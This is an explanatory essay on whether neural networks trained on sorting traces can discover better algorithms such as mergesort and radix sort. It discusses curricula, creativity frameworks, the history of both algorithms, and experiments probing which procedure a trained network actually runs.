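*A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort* (Liu, 2026) shows a learned search of this kind beating human designs, though on a narrower problem. Shellsort first sorts numbers that are far apart in the list, then numbers that are closer together, and finally neighbours. Its speed depends on the sequence of distances, or gaps, and people have been proposing sequences for more than sixty years. Liu's system searched over small programs that generate gaps, without using any known sequence as a target. A transformer suggested which of eight kinds of edit to try, and the system ran each new program and counted its comparisons and moves.

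Five separate runs tried 40,647 different program behaviours in total, and all five found the same family of rules, in which each gap is a little over twice the previous one. After further tuning, the best sequence needed fewer operations on average than seven classical sequences on lists of 10 to 100 million numbers. Its margin over the two best classical sequences was under 0.1 per cent.

The system picked 35 per cent of its edits at random, so that every edit remained possible even if the transformer became overconfident. A model trained only to imitate traces lacks this safeguard. But Liu fixed Shellsort in advance, so the search could change only the gaps.

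### When each stage starts from the last

Staged rewards reduce the number of attempts much as returning to intermediate states does in Foster and colleagues' theory. If a model that has mastered one split has a 10^−4 chance per attempt of making the next, it needs about 90,000 attempts to make all nine in stages, compared with 10^36 to make them all at once. It also needs enough training to make each rare success reliable. Achille and Soatto's bound for two successive stages is the product of their search times. A check between the stages lets the learner keep the first result and continue from there, so the times add instead of multiplying.

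Mergesort therefore only has to be directly reachable from the version with 256 pieces, which has to be directly reachable from the version with 128, and so on back to bubble sort.

A curriculum, meaning a sequence of tasks of rising difficulty, can serve the same purpose when the final task offers no partial credit. In Schmidhuber's experiments, a search that started with 71 instructions ran for a week on a personal computer and solved the Towers of Hanoi for no more than three disks. He then added two instructions and gave the search an easier family of tasks first, writing k ones followed by k twos for every k up to 30. In about a third of a day, it found a short program that called itself and solved all of these easier tasks.

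When the search returned to the Towers of Hanoi, it found the general solution in about three days. The winning program began with three instructions that raised the probability of the earlier program's instructions in the code that followed, including those for defining a procedure and making it call itself, but it didn't use the earlier program as a part. Schmidhuber estimates that the easier tasks made the search about a thousand times faster, and that it would have taken years without them.

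### Beating the teacher by averaging

A model can outperform its teachers without any reward, and people sometimes cite this against the claim that imitators stay within what they were shown. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in chess games between humans rated no higher than a set limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at close to 1500.

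The improvement came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable outputs. Suppose that, of ten players given the same position, four would play the best move and the other six would each make a different mistake. A model that imitates the group perfectly plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, like the average player. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted, and here that is the best move.

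Zhang and colleagues proved that, if every teacher is equally represented in every position, an imitator sampled at the normal temperature can't do better than its best teacher. A lower temperature makes the imitator favor the moves most teachers would choose, but this also requires teachers who make different mistakes. One model, trained on games by chess players rated up to 1500, failed to surpass them, and the researchers suggest that its data were less varied.

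Sampling at a lower temperature does not turn bubble sort into mergesort. Error-free bubble sort traces all take the same next step from a given state, so a lower temperature only makes the model follow bubble sort more strictly. If the traces instead come from sorters who each get one bubble sort step in ten wrong at random, choosing the most common next step removes the errors, and the model sorts more reliably than any of them. It still makes 499,500 comparisons on a thousand numbers. Adding traces of other algorithms doesn't help either, because the most common step is always one that already appears in the traces. Zhang and colleagues themselves warn that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

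Their follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes other ways a model can surpass a group of teachers. It showed that a model can learn to rely on whichever teacher knows the subject, if teachers write mostly about what they know. A sorter could likewise use one known algorithm on short lists and another on long ones, and do better overall than either alone.

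The ability to combine knowledge that no single teacher has is more relevant to mergesort. Abreu and colleagues invented a world of people and places and divided the facts about it among simulated experts. They asked the trained model questions that required one fact from each of two experts. It answered 34 per cent correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule. When it could write down the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60 per cent correctly. So a model trained by imitation can combine known facts, though unreliably. The researchers add that their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

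### Who supplies the parts

The sceptic's best reply is that mergesort looks easy to find because someone who already knew the algorithm made it so. Merging is most of the difference between mergesort and bubble sort. If the model had to write out the merge operation using twelve more instructions in the language with six-bit instructions, the factor in Levin's search would be multiplied by 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21.

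Schmidhuber is open about how much a designer contributes. He supplied an instruction for moving a disk and raised the starting probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful. He also calculated that if he had used hindsight to keep only the seven instructions that the core of the solution needs, those seven would have been about 13 million times more probable than under an even choice among all 73. By comparison, what the system learned by itself from easier tasks contributed a factor of a thousand.

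With the wrong operations, the same reward would steadily improve the model's procedure without leading it to mergesort. Suppose the model can only swap neighbours, as in bubble sort traces. It can still sort two halves separately and then combine them by moving each number from the right half leftwards until it meets a smaller one. On a random list of a thousand numbers, this takes about 375,000 comparisons instead of 499,500, so the reward favours the split. Further splits reduce the number of comparisons, but only to around 250,000, because each swap of neighbours puts only one pair of numbers in the right order, and a random list has 249,750 pairs in the wrong order on average.

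If the model has a scratch list but has to build merging itself, it gets no reward for the intermediate steps. A half-finished merge loses numbers or leaves them out of order, so it fails the check and scores worse than plain bubble sort. The designer can add partial credit for nearly sorted lists, but Li and colleagues found that although this speeds up learning to sort correctly, it can leave a model stuck with an inefficient method.

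Whether a stage earns a higher reward also depends on what the reward counts and which lists the model trains on. The table counts only comparisons, leaving out splitting, calling and copying. If the reward counts those too, simple methods do better on short lists, and training only on short lists would not favour a change. The order of the numbers also matters. On a thousand numbers already in order, bubble sort needs 999 comparisons if it may stop after a pass without a swap, while the version that sorts two halves and merges them needs 1,498.

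One task in Schmidhuber's curriculum was to write ones and twos. His system solved the first five cases by adding more and more instructions to the same clumsy program. It then started over and found a short program that called itself. By his analysis, the five earlier solutions didn't help it find that program.

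## The view that recombination is possible but a new kind of operation is not

Someone could accept only one of Chaubard's two predictions. On this middle view, a model trained on bubble sort could discover mergesort, because mergesort only recombines familiar operations such as comparing, copying and splitting a list. The model could not discover radix sort, because radix sort reads digits, which no comparison sort does.

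The vocabulary for this view comes from work on creativity. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity produces new ideas within an accepted style or theory, whose rules determine what is possible. Transformational creativity changes or drops one of those rules. For example, the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

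Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to history from ideas that are new only to whoever has them. If a model trained on bubble sort traces came up with mergesort, the idea would be new only to the model. She thinks a theory of creativity has to explain this second kind of novelty.

### What the categories mean for a model

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turns Boden's categories into a mathematics test for language models. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does the same for programming, with a benchmark called DELTA. Both groups train a model on some problems and test it on others that differ in a chosen way.

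An exploratory test problem requires the same skill as the training problems but on a harder case, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one. For a model trained on bubble sort, the harder case would be a longer list. A compositional problem combines two skills that the model practised separately. In DELTA, a model might learn to simulate objects bouncing in a rotating box, and rotating objects bouncing in a fixed box, before it has to write a program in which both rotate. A transformative problem looks like the training problems, but the familiar method no longer works and the model needs a qualitatively different one.

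In one of OMEGA's transformative problems, the model is trained to count the five-letter words that can be made from a small stock of letters, working through the cases one by one. The test is to count the words of length n that can be made from three letters with n−1 copies of each. The quick way is to count all 3^n strings and subtract the three that use only one letter.

After reinforcement learning, models combined separately taught skills fairly often in DELTA's programs but seldom in OMEGA's mathematics, and they solved almost no transformative problems in either. This is the best evidence for the middle view. But the word-counting problem requires only powers and subtraction, which the model has surely seen thousands of times. It lacks the idea of using them here. OMEGA's transformative problems therefore require a change of method, whereas Kekulé changed a rule about what could exist.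 The middle view is true only if models cannot make the second kind of change.

By OMEGA's definition, mergesort is itself transformative for a model that knows only bubble sort, because the problem is the same but the familiar method is slow and the better one is qualitatively different. It would count as compositional only if the model had practised merging separately, since OMEGA requires the training problems to cover every skill that a compositional test needs, and bubble sort traces contain no merges. Classing mergesort as recombination and radix sort as something more therefore assumes a model that has seen a good deal more than bubble sort.

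Sun and colleagues suggest that programs were easier to combine than mathematics because code combines structurally, by joining modules, while mathematical problems often require new reasoning steps. Mergesort seems to need some of both. Joining a merge routine to a sorting routine is structural, but the idea of sorting the halves separately takes a new reasoning step.

In 2009, however, Boden considered combination the hardest of the three for computers, because nearly all combinations are worthless and programs lacked the knowledge of the world to pick out the good ones. That obstacle is largely absent in sorting, where a program can identify good algorithms by checking their output and counting comparisons.

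### Radix sort, one digit at a time

Suppose the model may read digits, and it has to sort the thousand numbers from 000 to 999, shuffled. In one attempt, instead of bubble-sorting the whole list, the model drops the numbers into ten buckets by first digit, bubble-sorts each bucket, and reads the buckets back in order. Each bucket holds 100 numbers and takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 comparisons, so all ten take 49,500. The model can then treat each bucket the same way, using the next digit:

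| Digits used before bubble sort takes over | Digit reads | Comparisons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 499,500 | 499,500 |
| First | 1,000 | 49,500 | 50,500 |
| First and second | 2,000 | 4,500 | 6,500 |
| All three | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |

Each step toward radix sort reduces the number of operations, even if the reward counts a digit read the same as a comparison. The first step removes 449,000 operations, compared with about 249,000 for the first split on the way to mergesort. After two digits, the total is below the 8,530 comparisons that any comparison sort needs in the worst case. Radix sort also takes three similar changes instead of nine, and it needs no merge routine. So once the model can read digits, radix sort looks easier to reach than mergesort, which is a difficulty for the middle view.

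The first step saves comparisons even when the keys aren't perfectly spread out. Two random three-digit keys share a first digit one time in ten, so random keys would need an average of 49,950 comparisons after the first step. If all thousand keys start with the same digit, though, the first step takes 1,000 reads and saves no comparisons.

This path leads to the version of radix sort that starts from the first digit. The more familiar version, which starts from the last digit, has no such path. Bucketing by the last digit leaves the list out of order, and plain bubble sort still makes all 499,500 comparisons. Adding a pass on the middle digit only adds another 1,000 reads. Nothing is saved until a third pass finishes sorting the list and makes bubble sort unnecessary.

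If the interface, meaning what the model can observe and which instructions it can issue, returns only the results of comparisons between items, no search will find radix sort. More computing power, a better reward or a larger network would not help, because the model lacks information that radix sort needs. For example, the first number is smaller in both the list 11 12 and the list 19 21, so comparisons give the model no basis for treating the two lists differently. Radix sort by first digit would put 11 and 12 in the same bucket, but 19 and 21 in different ones.

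For interfaces between these extremes, it is unclear what counts as "a new kind of operation". If the model can compare an item with a constant it chooses, such as 500, it can find a first digit in at most four comparisons, or 3.4 on average for evenly spread keys. The first split would then take about 3,400 comparisons and save 450,000. If the model can do arithmetic, reading a digit is also a recombination, since dividing 54 by 10 gives 5 with remainder 4, which are the two digits.

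To predict "swap" after "compare 54 16", a language model trained on written traces has to work out that 54 is larger. If each digit is a separate token, the natural way to do that is to compare the leading digits. So a model trained only on traces of comparison sorts may already read digits internally in order to imitate them. Its traces contain no step that moves a number to a bucket chosen by one of its digits. The model may be very unlikely to produce such a step, even though the digit information the step needs is available.

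### Two sets of rules

Boden concedes that no clear line separates exploration from transformation, because any rule change, however trivial, allows something that was impossible before. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) made her scheme more precise by splitting the rules into a set R, which determines what belongs to the space, and a set T, which determines how a particular creator moves through it. An expert organist and a struggling student may both follow the rules of a Bach chorale (R), but their techniques (T) differ, so some harmonisations that the rules allow are beyond the student.

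For a learned sorter, R corresponds to the interface, which determines the procedures that the available instructions can express. T corresponds to the trained model, which assigns a probability to each possible next step. Imitation and reinforcement learning both change T but not R.

With this split, the strict impossibility in the middle view comes from R, which a designer sets. Radix sort is outside the space when the interface returns only comparisons, and inside it when the interface supplies digits. Once it is inside, whether a model finds it depends, as with mergesort, on how improbable its steps are and whether partial versions earn a reward. "Transformative" does describe something about the algorithm, since moving from comparisons to buckets is a change of method, but the impossibility comes entirely from the available operations.

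Wiggins argues that transformation, in which a system changes R itself, is exploration in the space of possible rule sets. Boden reports an objection from the theorists Pattee and Cariani that such a search still can't go beyond what the programmer foresaw. They argue that a program might improve a light sensor but could never acquire its first one, because the designer has already decided which kinds of data it can respond to. By the same argument, a sorter that can only compare items could never acquire the ability to read their digits.

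Boden's counterexample is an experiment by Bird and Layzell at the University of Sussex. They used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillator circuits in real hardware and, to their surprise, got a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. The circuit was a physical object exposed to radio waves, so it could use them whether or not its designers intended it to. A software sorter could do something similar only if its interface revealed unintended information, for instance if comparing two numbers took longer when they shared their leading digits.

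### How people found the two algorithms

The history of radix sort weakens the contrast between people, who evidently came up with it, and models, which on this view can recombine known operations but not invent a new kind.

Knuth, in *The Art of Computer Programming*, traces radix sort to the American census. By 1880 the Census Bureau was collecting more data than it could process, and its employee Herman Hollerith built an electric machine to count punched cards. When an operator pressed a card between two plates, pins passed through the holes into pools of mercury, completing circuits that advanced counting dials and opened one of 26 lids in a sorting box. The operator then dropped the card in. Hollerith therefore arrived at sorting by reading holes as a by-product of building a machine to count, without having to abandon comparison.

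The remaining problem was how to sort on several digits. Hollerith's patent mentions sorting "separately for each column" but doesn't give the order of the columns. According to technikum29's *The function of the punch card sorter*, someone sorting three-digit numbers by hand would start with the hundreds, then sort each pile by tens and each of those piles by units. On a machine with ten digit pockets, that would take one run for the whole deck, ten for the piles and a hundred for the smaller piles, or 111 in all. Starting with the units takes three runs of the whole deck.

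Knuth calls this units-first trick nonobvious and presumes that an anonymous machine operator discovered it and passed it on. The earliest mention he knew of is an incidental remark in a 1930 article, four decades after the 1890 census, though operators may have used the trick long before then. It uses the same passes in reverse order, so it required no new operation. The incentive for it is missing from the table above. Both orders read every card three times, so a reward that counts digit reads scores them equally, while one that counts runs or piles strongly favours starting with the units.

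Mergesort's history starts with a machine too, though one that had not yet been built. Knuth (1970), in *Von Neumann's First Computer Program*, analyses a 1945 manuscript in which John von Neumann wrote a sorting program for that machine, the EDVAC. Von Neumann knew that his proposed instructions could handle arithmetic, and he chose sorting to test whether they could also control a complicated non-arithmetic process. With sorting, he could compare his program's speed with that of IBM's sorting machines.

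Merging was already routine office work by then. The Computer History Museum's *Type 77 Collator* describes an IBM machine, introduced in 1937, that merged two sorted stacks of punched cards into one. IBM first designed it for the Social Security Administration, and Columbia University Computing History gives its speed as 480 cards a minute. This doesn't prove that von Neumann got the idea from the collator, but merging was available eight years before his program. He added a way to build an entire sort out of merges.

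On this evidence, people found both algorithms largely by recombining what they had, and the new operations came from machines built for other purposes. People have an advantage over a model behind a fixed interface because they can build another machine. The people who found these algorithms had also seen far more than one sorting method, so neither case is much of a guide to what a person who had seen only bubble sort would do.

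### An experiment with fruit and a balance

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing this directly in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. They asked people to sort fruits by weight on a screen. The weights were hidden, and participants could only place two fruits on a balance to see which was heavier, as in a comparison sort.

The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed 79, whose scores on a reasoning test were close to the average. Everyone practised merging two short, already sorted rows of fruit and sorting rows of six to ten. Nobody was taught mergesort. During sorting practice, participants saw how many comparisons a robot had needed for the same row, and the instructions encouraged them to use fewer, which is roughly the efficiency reward from the previous sections.

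The four groups differed in whether they practised merging or sorting first, and in whether they saw worked explanations of merging. All of them took the sorting test last. Ai and colleagues then matched each participant's sequence of comparisons against 24 versions of known algorithms. The table shows the strategy whose share of attempts grew most in each group, and how many people used it at least once:

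| Practised first | Explanations of merging | Strategy that grew most | Users in practice | Users in test | Mergesort's share of test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | Quicksort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2.5% |
| Merging | No | Mergesort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 10% |
| Sorting | Yes | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 2.5% |
| Sorting | No | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 5.3% |

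(Quicksort picks one item and divides the rest into lighter and heavier. Insertion sort places items one at a time into a row that is already in order, and dictionary sort does the same but finds each place by repeatedly halving the row.)

The groups that practised merging first also sorted more accurately in the test, but the explanations did not significantly affect accuracy. Ai and colleagues describe the results as a rediscovery of divide-and-conquer methods, which solve a problem by splitting it into smaller ones.

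The numbers of users overstate the change. The test had eight sorting questions and the practice only four, so everyone had twice as many chances to use a strategy at least once. If people in the second group had kept using mergesort at their practice rate of 2.5 per cent per attempt, three or four of them would have used it in the test. Nine did, so the effect is probably real but small. Across all four groups, people used mergesort in about 32 of 632 test attempts, or 5 per cent. Between a fifth and about a third of the test attempts in each group matched none of the algorithms.

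Every group practiced merging, so the experiment can't show how often people would have invented it themselves. It shows that some people who know how to merge, which is the main part of mergesort, and have a reason to reduce the number of comparisons will occasionally put together something like mergesort. This is recombination, though not very reliable. Participants couldn't have discovered radix sort, because a balance shows only which fruit is heavier. With a kitchen scale that displayed grams, they could have started by putting fruits weighing 100 to 199 grams in one pile and those weighing 200 to 299 grams in another.

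## Which algorithm a trained network runs, and how one can tell

Ai and colleagues could match people to known algorithms because they had a record of every weighing. Such a record is harder to get from a neural network. Some networks print a trace, but the printed steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and the internal computation is a long series of unlabeled multiplications. The first dispute is whether training on traces determines which algorithm the network runs, and settling it requires tests that can distinguish algorithms with identical outputs.

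### Counting, comparing and relabelling

One test is to count the network's steps on lists of different lengths. Going from 500 numbers to 1,000 roughly quadruples bubble sort's comparisons. Mergesort's worst-case comparisons grow by a factor of 2.25, and radix sort's digit reads exactly double if the numbers keep three digits. The growth rate can therefore rule out a family of algorithms even if we don't know what each step does.

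Counting a network's steps can be misleading, because one step can contain many comparisons. In a transformer, or in a graph network (which has one node per item and passes messages between nodes), every item can receive information from every other item in one step. In principle, the network could then count, for each number, how many others are smaller, which gives that number's final position. It would need the same few steps for a list of any length, but one of those steps would contain n(n−1) comparisons for a list of n numbers.

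Designers can also build the growth rate into the network. Andrychowicz and Kurach (2016), in *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory*, gave a recurrent network a memory shaped like a binary tree, in which reaching any item takes about log₂ n steps, so writing out n items takes about n log n steps whatever the network learns. It learned to sort from unsorted lists and their sorted versions, without traces, and got 0.04 per cent of lists wrong at the training lengths of up to 32 items. Its number of steps grows at the same rate as mergesort's, but it uses a different procedure. A small version that the researchers examined went to the smallest remaining item each time, using a number at each branch of the tree that marked which side that item was on.

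A second test compares the network's intermediate states with the teacher's. This requires a decoder, a trained component that translates the network's internal numbers into a prediction, such as the current order of the list. A decoder can fail even when the internal state is correct. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) found that networks trained on a graph search algorithm gave very accurate answers while their predicted traces quickly went wrong, and suggested that decoding errors might be the cause.

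The third test is to relabel the keys, which means replacing the numbers with others in the same relative order. For example, 20 54 16 36 becomes 41 43 40 42. In both lists the third number is the smallest, followed by the first, the fourth and the second.

```
keys                   20 54 16 36       41 43 40 42
bubble sort, walk 1    keep swap swap    keep swap swap
             walk 2    swap keep         swap keep
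             walk 3    keep              keep
radix sort,  pass 1    20 54 16 36       40 41 42 43
             pass 2    16 20 36 54       40 41 42 43
```

Like any comparison sort, bubble sort makes the same decisions on both lists. Radix sort's first pass, on the last digit, leaves the first list unchanged and completely sorts the second. The two algorithms produce the same final outputs, so telling them apart requires looking at the steps.

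A comparison sort takes the same steps on any two lists whose items are in the same relative order. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, used this property to train a graph network. They gave it pairs of such lists and rewarded similar internal states at every step. They also measured how often an item's closest match in the other list was the item of the same rank. Even without the reward for similarity, the network relied mainly on relative order.

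A network that does not read digits may still fail the relabelling test if it represents numbers imprecisely and the new keys are close together. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found transformers that sorted random lists perfectly but failed on runs of consecutive integers, such as the right-hand list above. A careful experimenter would therefore try several relabellings, some with wide gaps between the keys.

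### The insertion-sort network that had the answer too early

Most experiments on learning from traces use the CLRS benchmark, which supplies traces of thirty textbook algorithms. The intermediate states recorded in these traces are called hints. The usual model is a graph network that applies the same update at every step, with decoders that predict the next hint and, at the end, the output. Training minimises the sum of the output error and all the hint errors.

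In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's official baseline on insertion sort, with the items inserted from left to right. Over 1,000 training updates, the output error fell quickly while the hint error barely changed. Accuracy on a representative hint stayed low at all 15 steps of sorting a 16-item list.

They then took the decoder that normally produces the final answer and applied it at every earlier step, on 64 lists of 16 items. It gave a fully sorted list for 5 of them at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 by step 10. Insertion sort itself finished 5 of the lists at step 14 and the other 59 at step 15.

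So the network did not follow the steps it was trained on, at least on most of these lists, and a poor hint decoder can't account for the result. By step 4, insertion sort has put about five items in order and has not read the other eleven. If a decoder can recover the complete order from the network's state at that point, the state contains information that insertion sort would not yet have.

It is unknown which procedure the network ran instead. Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that one cannot identify the procedure from an early answer, and that they used the decoder at steps where it does not normally operate. Their training curves are also short. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained for up to 10,000 updates, and more training might have brought the hint error down. Their own look at insertion sort suggests that hints have some effect. When a network was trained with hints, its hint predictions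 changed in a partly sequential order, whereas a network trained without them had almost its whole answer within the first few steps.

Training on traces can determine which algorithm a network runs if the designer leaves it no alternative. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a second network in which each item exchanges values only with its neighbours. They supplied the result of every comparison, and after each step they forced each item's state into one of six roles, such as "the item being inserted". Trained on lists of 16, the network followed insertion sort perfectly on lists of 128. It also needed a direct training signal for when an item had reached its place, without which it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16.

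Earlier networks with narrow interfaces were similarly faithful to the algorithms they were trained on. The controller that Li and colleagues trained on quicksort traces matched its teacher at every list size, and *Neural Execution Engines* (Yan, Swersky and colleagues, 2020) described a network that ran mergesort on lists of 100 after training on lists of 8 or fewer. Chaubard's narrow claim holds best for networks like these. But the designer has to know the algorithm in detail beforehand, and a sorter that can only swap neighbours could not have run mergesort anyway.

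### A perfect imitator can still go wrong

The CLRS baseline's results could reflect poor imitation, in which case they would be little evidence about the argument from the training optimum. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) address this in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* by studying networks that imitated perfectly. They trained the networks on breadth-first search, which starts at one point of a graph and reaches the points one link away, then those two links away, and so on. The 6,000 training graphs had at most 16 points each, and almost all were no more than five links deep.

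Six of the 23 networks trained with the standard method failed on much deeper, densely connected graphs, although each had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. On a graph of 1,024 points, one of the six was exact for 15 steps, then began marking points as reached too early at step 16. By step 17 it had marked every point, long before the search could have reached them all.

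The trigger was the number of links at each point, an input that breadth-first search doesn't need. In the dense test graphs, this number was near or beyond the top of the range seen in training, and it gradually pushed the networks' internal state off course. Holding this input at a typical value fixed the networks without retraining. Adding 200 dense graphs to the training data also fixed the problem.

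The imitation argument does not cover states missing from the traces, and in those states this network ran a broken breadth-first search. Nothing in the training favoured a better procedure there, so there was no reason to expect one.

### Two ways to find the next number

Gatmiry and colleagues trained small transformers to sort without showing them any traces. Each model received a list of 16 different integers and had to print them from smallest to largest. The transformers had two attention layers, though one is enough for this task. In an attention layer, each position takes information from all earlier positions, mostly from those it gives the highest weights.

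All the networks learned to sort lists of 16 perfectly. The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others fell to about zero. The networks had been trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Single-stage networks don't need the second layer. Their first layer gives weight to an average of about 3.6 numbers a little larger than the one just printed, and the rest of the network picks the right one. In two-stage networks, the first layer appears to supply a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second searches between the number just printed and that limit. At typical spacings, the second layer's strongest weight falls on the correct number about 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for the first layer's.

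With equal starting scales in both layers and integers up to 128, 26 of 100 networks became two-stage. All of them did when the second layer's starting scale was raised from 0.010 to 0.013, and none did when the first layer's was raised to 0.012. Networks also became two-stage more often when the task was harder. Nearly all were single-stage with integers up to 64, and most were two-stage with integers up to 512.

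Only the two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between neighbouring values. With integers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 on a list of 16 and only 2 on a list of 128. Single-stage networks have trouble distinguishing such close values, while in two-stage networks the first layer specialises in small gaps and the second handles larger ones.

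Networks can also sort longer lists without the second stage. When each layer had two attention heads (parallel sets of weights), every network the researchers trained for this comparison was single-stage, and all of them did so. The pattern reversed on the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, where single-stage networks did better on long lists than two-stage ones.

The title calls these two sorting algorithms, which is a looser use of the term than a textbook's. Both repeatedly find and print the next larger number, as selection sort does, but they search for it differently. Since standard attention computes a weight for every earlier number each time, the work in both grows at least as fast as n². Still, the experiment shows that the data and network design together don't always determine the internal procedure, and that a small difference in starting weights can then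 decide it.

### With traces, without them, and with the wrong ones

If a network departs from its traces anyway, do they help? Rodionov and Prokhorenkova compared training with and without hints on the CLRS sorting tasks, using up to 16 items in training and 64 in the test. The scores are the percentage of items for which the network correctly named the item that comes just before it in sorted order:

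| Teacher | Standard training with hints | Their network without hints | The same, plus relabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Bubble sort | 79.9 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Quicksort | 70.5 | 90.7 | 98.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 90.7 | 98.7 |

The last two columns repeat because without hints the four tasks have the same inputs and outputs. Better use of hints closes much of the gap. An earlier method, which taught the network to ignore whatever doesn't matter to the current step, scored between 92.7 and 95.2 on the four sorts. The scores overstate how well all the methods sort, because one wrong item makes the whole list wrong. If errors were independent, a score of 98.7 would mean fewer than half of the 64-item lists came out entirely right.

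They also varied how many steps the network without hints could take:

| Steps allowed | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| As many as insertion sort (grows as n) | 90.7 | 8.2 |
| As many as bubble sort (grows as n²) | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| As many as quicksort (grows as n log n) | 91.1 | 8.2 |
| As many as heapsort (grows as n log n) | 89.7 | 7.4 |

The differences are far smaller than the standard errors. Bubble sort needs 2,016 comparisons for 64 items, so a network that made one comparison per step could not have finished it when the number of steps allowed grows only as n. The result is consistent with a network that processes the items in parallel and benefits little from extra steps. It also shows why counting steps cannot identify the algorithm when the experimenter sets the number of steps.

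Language models that print their traces raise a different problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some were trained on solutions alone, some on solutions preceded by traces of A*, a standard search algorithm, and some on solutions preceded by A* traces taken at random from other mazes. On new mazes of the same kind, the models solved 10.0, 79.9 and 83.3 per cent respectively.

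The model trained on swapped traces never printed a valid trace for the maze it was given, so it can't have found the path by running A* in its printed steps. Likewise, a flawless printed bubble sort would not prove that a model got its answer by bubble sort.

The model trained on correct traces did better on this test. On familiar mazes, 97.7 per cent of its correct solutions came with a valid trace. For a similar model, trained on shorter traces and tested on mazes that needed longer ones, the share was only 51.8 per cent in the hardest group. Some of that drop may come from isolated errors, since one wrong step invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens. The second model's accuracy also fell, to 16.2 per cent, so it had not found a better search algorithm.

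Training on sorting traces doesn't guarantee success on longer lists either. In *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), an insertion-sort trace is the list after each insertion: 5 2 4 3 1, then 2 5 4 3 1, then 2 4 5 3 1, and so on. A two-billion-parameter language model trained on such traces of all thirty of the benchmark's algorithms could barely handle inputs longer than those in training, while graph networks could handle inputs four times as long.

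The form of the trace affects how well a model handles long problems. *The Imitation Game* (2025) broke traces into very small steps, each of which first fetches the data it needs, and this improved a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on longer problems. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues, 2025) trained models on traces of real programs and found that, on runs of up to 14,000 steps, it was better for the model to keep updating a self-contained record of the current state than to accumulate the whole history. Both changes help a model follow the procedure in its traces for longer, which is different from discovering a new one.

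### One program or a hundred traces

Source code specifies what an algorithm does on every list, whereas a trace records a single run. Most language models have seen far more source code than traces, the reverse of the situation in Chaubard's claim. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model can learn from the code alone.

The researchers generated small Python functions from loops, conditions and arithmetic, which no model could have seen before. In the first stage of training, a model saw the code of 100 functions and worked examples of running it. In the second, it saw only the code of 100 other functions. The researchers then gave the model the name of one of those functions, without its code, and asked for its result on a given input.

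Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, answered 37 per cent of these questions correctly. It did about as well after training on one piece of code as after training on up to 100 execution traces of the same function. A model that skipped the first stage learned little from the code. Even with the first stage, the model was less reliable than when it had the code in its prompt.

Training on code also corrected a bias that traces can introduce. When the examples of a letter-shifting cipher mostly used a few shifts, GPT-4o learned those shifts better than others. Training on the cipher's code gave more even results across shifts, and training on both code and examples worked best. A set of bubble sort traces can be biased in the same way if, for example, all its lists are short.

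Nobody in this study asked a model to improve an algorithm, so the study is no evidence that source code leads to new ones. It is still relevant to how large a change a model would need to reach one. A small edit to a program can change thousands of steps in its trace, so a model that has learned bubble sort as a program may need a much smaller change to reach mergesort than one that has learned it only as a sequence of steps.

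### Where this leaves the coverage argument

The coverage argument multiplies the probabilities of the steps a model samples. The insertion-sort network came to differ from its teacher through gradient descent instead, which changed its weights directly to reduce the error in its output. Any internal computation that reduces this error is acceptable, and the network does not have to sample a rare success first. The 10^−20 probability of a mergesort trace therefore does not limit what a network can learn to compute internally.

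The shortcut the network learned, however, takes more work than insertion sort or mergesort. In a fully connected graph network, 16 items exchange 16 × 15 = 240 messages at every step, or 960 in four steps, while insertion sort needs at most 120 comparisons in total. With 1,000 items, a single step takes 999,000 messages, over a hundred times the number of comparisons in a full mergesort. The shortcut appears fast only because the hardware handles the messages in parallel.

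It also does not make mergesort's steps more likely to appear in a printed trace. If a language model has computed the sorted order internally, the easiest departure from bubble sort might be to skip the remaining steps and print the answer. Because this would shorten the trace, a reward for brevity could well encourage it, but it would not give anyone a faster algorithm to run on another machine.

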